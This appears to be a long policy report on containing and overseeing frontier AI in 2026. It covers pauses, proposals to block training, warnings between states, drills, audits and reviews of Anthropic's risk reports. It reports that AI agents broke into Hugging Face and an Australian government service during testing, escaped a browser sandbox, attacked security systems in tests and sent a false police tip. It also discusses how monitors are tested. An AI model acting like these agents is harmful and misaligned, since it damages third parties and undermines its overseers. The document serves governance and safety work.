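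China took another approach to the agent OpenClaw. In March 2026, according to Bloomberg, government agencies and state-owned companies, including large banks, received notices warning them not to install it on office computers. This was restricted access, the second rung of the ladder, applied to deployers. This was practical because anyone could download OpenClaw, so no order to its developer could have recalled it.

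The Chinese state could act quickly because it controls those employers. The notices would not have stopped a private user from running the agent at home, and the affected offices lost whatever useful work it was doing. In a more serious emergency, China's Cybersecurity Law allows the State Council to approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular area. That is close to the most extreme response available, and a false alarm could disconnect millions of people.

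### OpenAI's pause of work on Astra

The best-documented pause so far was a company's own decision. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face breach.

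OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a partial pause in internal work on the Astra model. The company stopped work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. It also started monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. The framework required slower development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

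After the July breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. By 18 August it was also rewriting its safety framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had broken out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer running it. OpenAI still judged its safeguards sufficient for release, with tighter limits on who could use the most advanced hacking abilities.

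Part of the evidence came from a test modelled on the July breach. OpenAI gave agents the hardest ExploitGym tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. These are large improvements, but a capable model may recognize that it is being tested, and Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of the disguised requests. OpenAI relies on further filters and monitors to catch those.

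OpenAI warns that the new safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, even when it has no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A developer can pause a task in its chat service and ask the user to review it, but a task running through the programming interface stops. A false alarm would therefore do more harm to a company that uses the interface to run a customer's payments than to someone using the chat service.

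The episode is good evidence that a leading developer can pause important work on suspicion, without waiting for proof. It is much weaker evidence that companies will do so when they have more to lose by pausing. OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after July, and it decided for itself when to pause, what counted as fixed and when to resume.

### Amodei's proposal to block risky training

In November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that the government take over some of these decisions. Besides the risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits mentioned earlier, his essay calls for evaluators inside the companies and control over the pace of frontier development. Under his proposal, the government could block training it considers too risky, and a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

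This goes beyond what the large developers suggested in the spring. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts two of those plans. Under OpenAI's, an evaluator could not block a model's release, while under Anthropic's, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. In July the agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, so neither release rule would have helped, though a power over training could have.

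Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and a pause would delay its benefits.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, had made a similar objection to OpenAI's request for tougher rules in California. He argued that the cost of monitoring and safety staff could act as a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he accepted that the protections might still be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, 2026). A high threshold for coverage would answer much of this objection.

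After an earlier essay by Amodei in September, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. This is a good reason to distrust a law drafted by a company, but it also supports giving a public authority the final decision.

A harder problem is how officials would know which training to block. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* compares several rules:

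- **Stop improving models.** Companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Auditors can check this fairly easily, but companies could stockpile training data for later, and human researchers would continue to make models more efficient.
- **Limit computing power for research.** Companies must use, for example, 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. Publication gives them little reason to disguise other research as safety work.
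- **Use only older AI for research.** Models must be at least nine months old before they help develop new ones. Auditors would need to decide what counts as help.
- **Set a maximum risk.** Independent assessors estimate each company's risk, and the company must stay below a limit.

The project prefers the last rule if assessors can apply it well, because it rewards companies for making AI safer as well as for developing it more slowly. But the project's example of a limit is a 1% existential risk per month, a level it calls "enormously high". A company that stayed at that limit for a year would have about an 11% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. A government could also abuse a rule based on judgement more easily than a limit on computing power, which applies to every company equally.

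Amodei's proposed power to block training has the same weakness. Anthropic itself warned against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power" in its June policy paper. A legislature could reduce the danger by listing the triggers for a blocking order, such as a model that has evaded isolation, and by giving each order an expiry date, as with other urgent orders.

### Models for warnings between states

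A national authority cannot contain an agent running on servers in another country, but it can warn that country's government. The international systems for reporting diseases and nuclear accidents are two tested ways of organizing such warnings.

The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, in their 2005 version, bind nearly every country. Each must have a contact point that is available at all times. Officials have 48 hours to assess reports of an urgent event and 24 hours after the assessment to notify the WHO, if the event may be an international emergency. For events other than the diseases that countries must always report, officials ask four questions:

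1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them, which matters because governments have reasons to stay silent. For example, South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days other countries banned flights from the region.

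The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident followed the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. The Soviet Union had said nothing publicly for two days, until after monitors at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Under the convention, a state must notify others "forthwith" if an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and affect another state's safety. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident to the affected states, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The convention has no penalty for failing to notify, but radiation is hard to hide from neighbouring states.

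AI has no comparable treaty. Both models would be useful in drafting one, especially because neither requires anyone to wait for deaths. AI incidents are harder to detect from outside than radiation, so a treaty would need a trusted body that can receive unofficial reports and follow up on them, as the WHO can.

An AI version of the health test could consist of four questions: is the incident serious, was the AI's behaviour unexpected, has the incident reached or could it reach another country, and could that country mistake it for an attack? Answering yes to any two would require a notice within 24 hours. The escape of a frontier model's weights would always require one.

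In June 2026, for instance, an OpenAI model undergoing training and evaluation entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, so the harm may have been small. But the behaviour was unexpected, it crossed a border and Australia could have mistaken it for espionage. Under this test, the United States would have had to tell Australia within a day of assessing the incident. Herbosch notes that OpenAI has not said whether it reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, and no rule clearly made the US or Australian government responsible for telling others.

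### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The most important AI channel between states is new and unfinished. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a dialogue on AI and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported.

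US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and Chinese governments should each be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents qualified or what should follow an alert. The next talks were due in November, and Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described them as upcoming on the 24th.

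Chinese expectations are fairly specific. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists a shared definition of "major risk" and rules on which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and the consequences of not reporting. China and the United States will find it hard to agree on consequences, since neither is likely to let the other punish it. A shared definition is more achievable and more urgent, because a duty officer needs to be able to tell quickly whether an event qualifies.

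The main benefit of the channel may be to prevent a war. A Chinese expert quoted in *AI Safety in China* warns that one country could misread a malfunctioning AI as a deliberate attack. If an agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American addresses. American officials could call within hours to tell them which addresses to block and confirm that the laboratory had stopped the agent. But a government could also use such a call to disguise espionage as an accident, so the caller would need to supply evidence, such as the agent's logs, and the Chinese side would need to see the activity stop.

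Earlier talks show how easily a channel can lapse. The US and China held a first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel lapsed after the change of US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The delegations had also been poorly matched. Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing's team included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

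*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) recommends a standing dialogue informed by the two countries' military maritime talks. It concludes that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. The scope would have to be narrow here because Beijing has warned of AI's dangers but rejected American calls to slow its development (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). The two governments could exchange a list of dangerous server addresses without agreeing on the pace of AI development, but they would need permanent staff on both sides who know whom to call.

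## Testing whether the mechanism works

A mechanism that looks complete on paper can still fail the first time somebody needs it. A regulator can look for faults beforehand by running exercises, auditing whether companies do what they promised, and measuring how long each step takes.

### An exercise with pass marks

The cheapest exercise is a discussion in which officials and company staff explain what they would do as an invented emergency develops. It quickly reveals disputes over who has authority. A live drill costs more, but it also reveals practical faults, such as an emergency number that still goes to someone who has left the company.

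In the following drill, an agent leaves a developer's test environment on a Saturday night and breaks into a hospital supplier's server in another country. A harmless program stands in for the agent. Outsiders write the scenario, since the participants would tend to choose an emergency they had prepared for. The participants know that a drill will happen that month, but not when. A controller releases each event on schedule and records the responses.

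| Hours | Injected event | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | A monitor flags an agent contacting an outside address | Staff pause the test by 0:30, unless they can show that the alarm is false |
| 0:10 | The duty engineer's manager does not answer the phone | The engineer pauses the test without the manager |
| 1:00 | Logs show that the agent has a password for the supplier's server | The developer reaches someone at the supplier who can cancel the password by 2:00 |
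| 3:00 | Another laboratory reports similar traffic, which is harmless | The incident office rules out a connection by 6:00 and does not ask the laboratory to stop work |
| 5:00 | A cloud company finds a copy of the agent and asks on what authority it should suspend the customer | Someone names the contract clause or legal power, and the company freezes the copy by 6:00 without wiping it |
| 8:00 | Officials in the supplier's country suspect an attack by a foreign state | The office sends them the agent's logs by 10:00 |
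| 12:00 | The developer asks to resume testing | The office refuses until an independent engineer has checked the isolation |

The Hugging Face attack spread widely in less than 13 hours, so the drill requires containment well within that time. The drill includes harmless traffic because an office that shuts down everything at the first alarm should also fail. A missed pause or a missed call to the supplier should fail the whole drill.

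This drill starts with a working alarm, so it cannot show whether the monitors would detect a real agent. To test that, the regulator can secretly plant harmless records of dangerous behaviour among the real ones and count how many the monitors catch. The test needs many records, because monitors that catch all of 20 planted records could still have a true miss rate as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Showing a miss rate below 1% would take about 300 planted records with no misses. The planted records must also resemble what a real agent would do, which is hard to arrange for behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

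### Measuring the delays

Measuring the time from event to detection, from detection to report, and from report to action shows where a mechanism is slow. Incidents from 2025 and 2026 give rough values for the first two intervals.

| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to warning or disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 days until OpenAI recognised the attack | The victim learned the same day, the public a day later |
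| A Claude model gains access to an outside system in January 2026 | About seven months | Public within six weeks |
| Claude sends a false tip to the Philadelphia police | 81 days for both intervals together | |
| Anthropic's biological-weapons filters do not run on contractors' traffic | Up to 11 months | About four months until the public report |

The January case comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In most of these incidents, detection took far longer than reporting, so a shorter legal deadline for reports would have saved relatively little time. None of the incidents gives a useful value for the third interval, because no rule required an authority to act on a report within a set time. For now, only a drill can measure that interval.

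A developer that misses most incidents can still have a better average detection time than one that catches them all. If one developer detects ten out of ten incidents in an average of five days, and another detects only two out of ten, but in an hour, the second has the better average. A regulator should therefore publish the intervals alongside the share of planted cases caught, and give the slowest case as well as the typical one. It should also take the time of the event from computer logs, because a company that chooses its own date of "detection" can shorten the second interval by recording a later date.

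### Comparing promises with conduct

An audit should catch failures like the missing filters. Anthropic first released models with filters against biological-weapons requests in May 2025. Until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the models this way and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, which reduces the danger, but a single malicious contractor could have used an unfiltered model for months.

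An auditor who read Anthropic's policy and tested the public product would have found the filters working. The auditor would have found the gap only by listing every route to the model and testing each one with a harmless prompt that the filters should block. A company can automate this check and run it daily.

Such an audit needs a precise promise, such as "every request passes through the filter", because nobody can disprove a vague one like "we apply appropriate safeguards". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about loss of control are mostly too vague to verify. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, wants outside evaluators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Scientists would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but could judge the evidence for themselves. Publication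 would also help show which evaluators do good work, and make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

Some details about a safeguard would help people evade it, so a regulator could receive the full evidence and publish everything except those details.

### What reviews of Anthropic found

METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, but partly for reasons outside Anthropic's own argument. In March 2026, METR reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, and said it agreed partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

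Two months later, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR, Anthropic judged what the model could do mainly from a survey of 16 staff, and counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if the other 15 had all answered no, the true share of staff who would say yes could be as high as 18%. METR also objected to how Anthropic framed the questions. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

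That later evidence reasonably supports a conclusion about an old model, but it is of little use for early warning because much of it arrived after customers had the model.

The review most relevant to loss of control appeared on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring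 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. A deeper investigation might have found that the safeguards were better or worse than the report described.

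The finding about capability means that a low risk rating in a developer's report can quickly become outdated. If a model is safe because it is weak, a regulator can infer little from its rating about the next, stronger model. Anthropic raised its own estimate from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Regulators who rely on developers' reports should therefore ask how high the risk would be if the model were much more capable and the safeguards stayed the same.

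The doubt about detection matters just as much. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer's models pose a high risk. If the developer's methods would reveal a high risk nine times in ten, a reassuring report lowers the chance to about 1%. If they would reveal it only half the time, the chance falls to just over 5%:

(0.10 × 0.5) ÷ (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) = 5.3%.

The calculation generously assumes that a safe model never causes a false alarm. Even so, the second report removes less than half of the regulator's worry. Planted cases would help show which of the two situations applies. The regulator should also read the unredacted version, because the public one made Anthropic's monitoring look better than the full text did to METR's reviewers.

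### How independent are the reviewers?

METR's access has since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, along with company computers and office space. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic could still redact non-public information from the November review of automated research, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

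In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit. He also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but banks cannot remove those supervisors.

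The most serious objection is that METR cannot order a pause, however candid it is. Its published criticisms are some evidence that its ties have not silenced it, though outsiders cannot know what it might have written without them. A government could keep the expertise and fix much of the problem by appointing the evaluators itself, paying them from a levy on all large developers and legally requiring developers to give them access.

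It could also compare companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes its pilot assessment of the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Asking several companies the same questions makes an unusually weak safeguard easier to spot. But these four companies chose to take part, and a company with more to hide could decline.

### Can public authorities do the checking?

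The EU has the legal powers but few people to use them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. If the unit assigned six people to each developer, as METR did at Anthropic, it could cover six developers, with nobody left to handle incidents. It can hire outside experts, but it needs enough experts of its own to judge their work.

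The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to test models, reduce risks and report incidents. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, sees the requests as ending a cooperative period in which developers had time to prepare. He is well informed but not neutral, since his firm represents developers. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser.

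Written questions are a sensible start for a small unit. One official can send the same list to 30 companies, and the Commission can fine a company that gives misleading answers. But the answers would not reveal that a filter isn't running if the company believes it is. The office could use the answers to choose a few companies for technical inspection.

For other countries, the broadest evidence is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and researchers at Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the writing. The report grades 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. The top two of its five grades, which run from S down to D, are S and A, and they indicate "relatively stable arrangements".

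| Capability | Countries graded S or A |
|---|---|
| Identifying risk signals and monitoring continuously | About two thirds |
| Responding to incidents, recovering and reviewing them | About 40% |
| Warning other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises | Fewer than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | About a quarter |
| Reducing risks, limiting permissions and controlling deployment | About a fifth |

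The indicator covering registration of AI systems, auditing of their activity and detection of anomalies was also among the weakest. About 16 countries have stable monitoring but only about ten have a stable response, so at least about six might notice a danger without being ready to act on it. High-income countries did better overall.

The study measures preparation that others can see, so a country with an unrehearsed plan on its website may get a better grade than one that holds secret drills. Some indicators combine separate capabilities. A country with a complete register of AI systems and no way to detect anomalies could get the same grade as one that can detect anomalies but has no register. Only three of the countries have lower-middle or low incomes, too few to say much about that group. The contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax, which have an interest in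 how governments regulate AI. The World Internet Conference itself warns against treating the results as a ranking. They are more useful as a list of what a government should test first, beginning with reporting and joint exercises.

### Voluntary and binding checks

The United States is relying on voluntary checks at the federal level. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in the White House accord of 29 September 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

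A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined anything and has no agreed standard to apply. The company also chooses the auditor, who may want the contract renewed. Still, the dates make it easy to see who has complied, and because the six rivals are acting together, each has less reason to fear that caution will put it behind.

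The commitments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 give some idea of what to expect. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, and four more joined later. When Stelling and colleagues scored the published frameworks in 2025, only twelve of the 20 signatories had one, and the best framework met about a third of the criteria.

The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Anthropic dropped its own version of that promise in February 2026. The Seoul commitments produced documents that outsiders could criticise, which is better than having none. But nobody could penalise the eight companies that had no framework. California's law has since added penalties for large developers.

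The main argument against binding rules is that they can keep a poor measure in use. Suppose a law passed in February 2026 had required staff surveys as evidence of what a model can do. By May, METR had found that Anthropic's survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, but developers might still be submitting such surveys. Companies would be spending money on an uninformative test, and the results might reassure officials. Cotra also thinks the science is too young for settled standards, though she expects the industry to need them eventually.

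One objection to voluntary measures is that companies drop them when competition makes them expensive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, including Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause and its weaker "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei answered that both changes were necessary for flexibility. He also listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, such as strict biological filters and support for California's law. His examples show that a company may voluntarily accept considerable costs, but not that it will keep doing so or that its rivals will do the same.

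The two arguments apply to different parts of a rule. A particular test can become obsolete in months, but the duties to hold a yearly drill, keep accurate logs and admit an independent auditor will probably remain useful for years. A legislature can make those duties binding and let the regulator choose the tests. It could also make each required test expire after two years, so the regulator has to justify it again or replace it.
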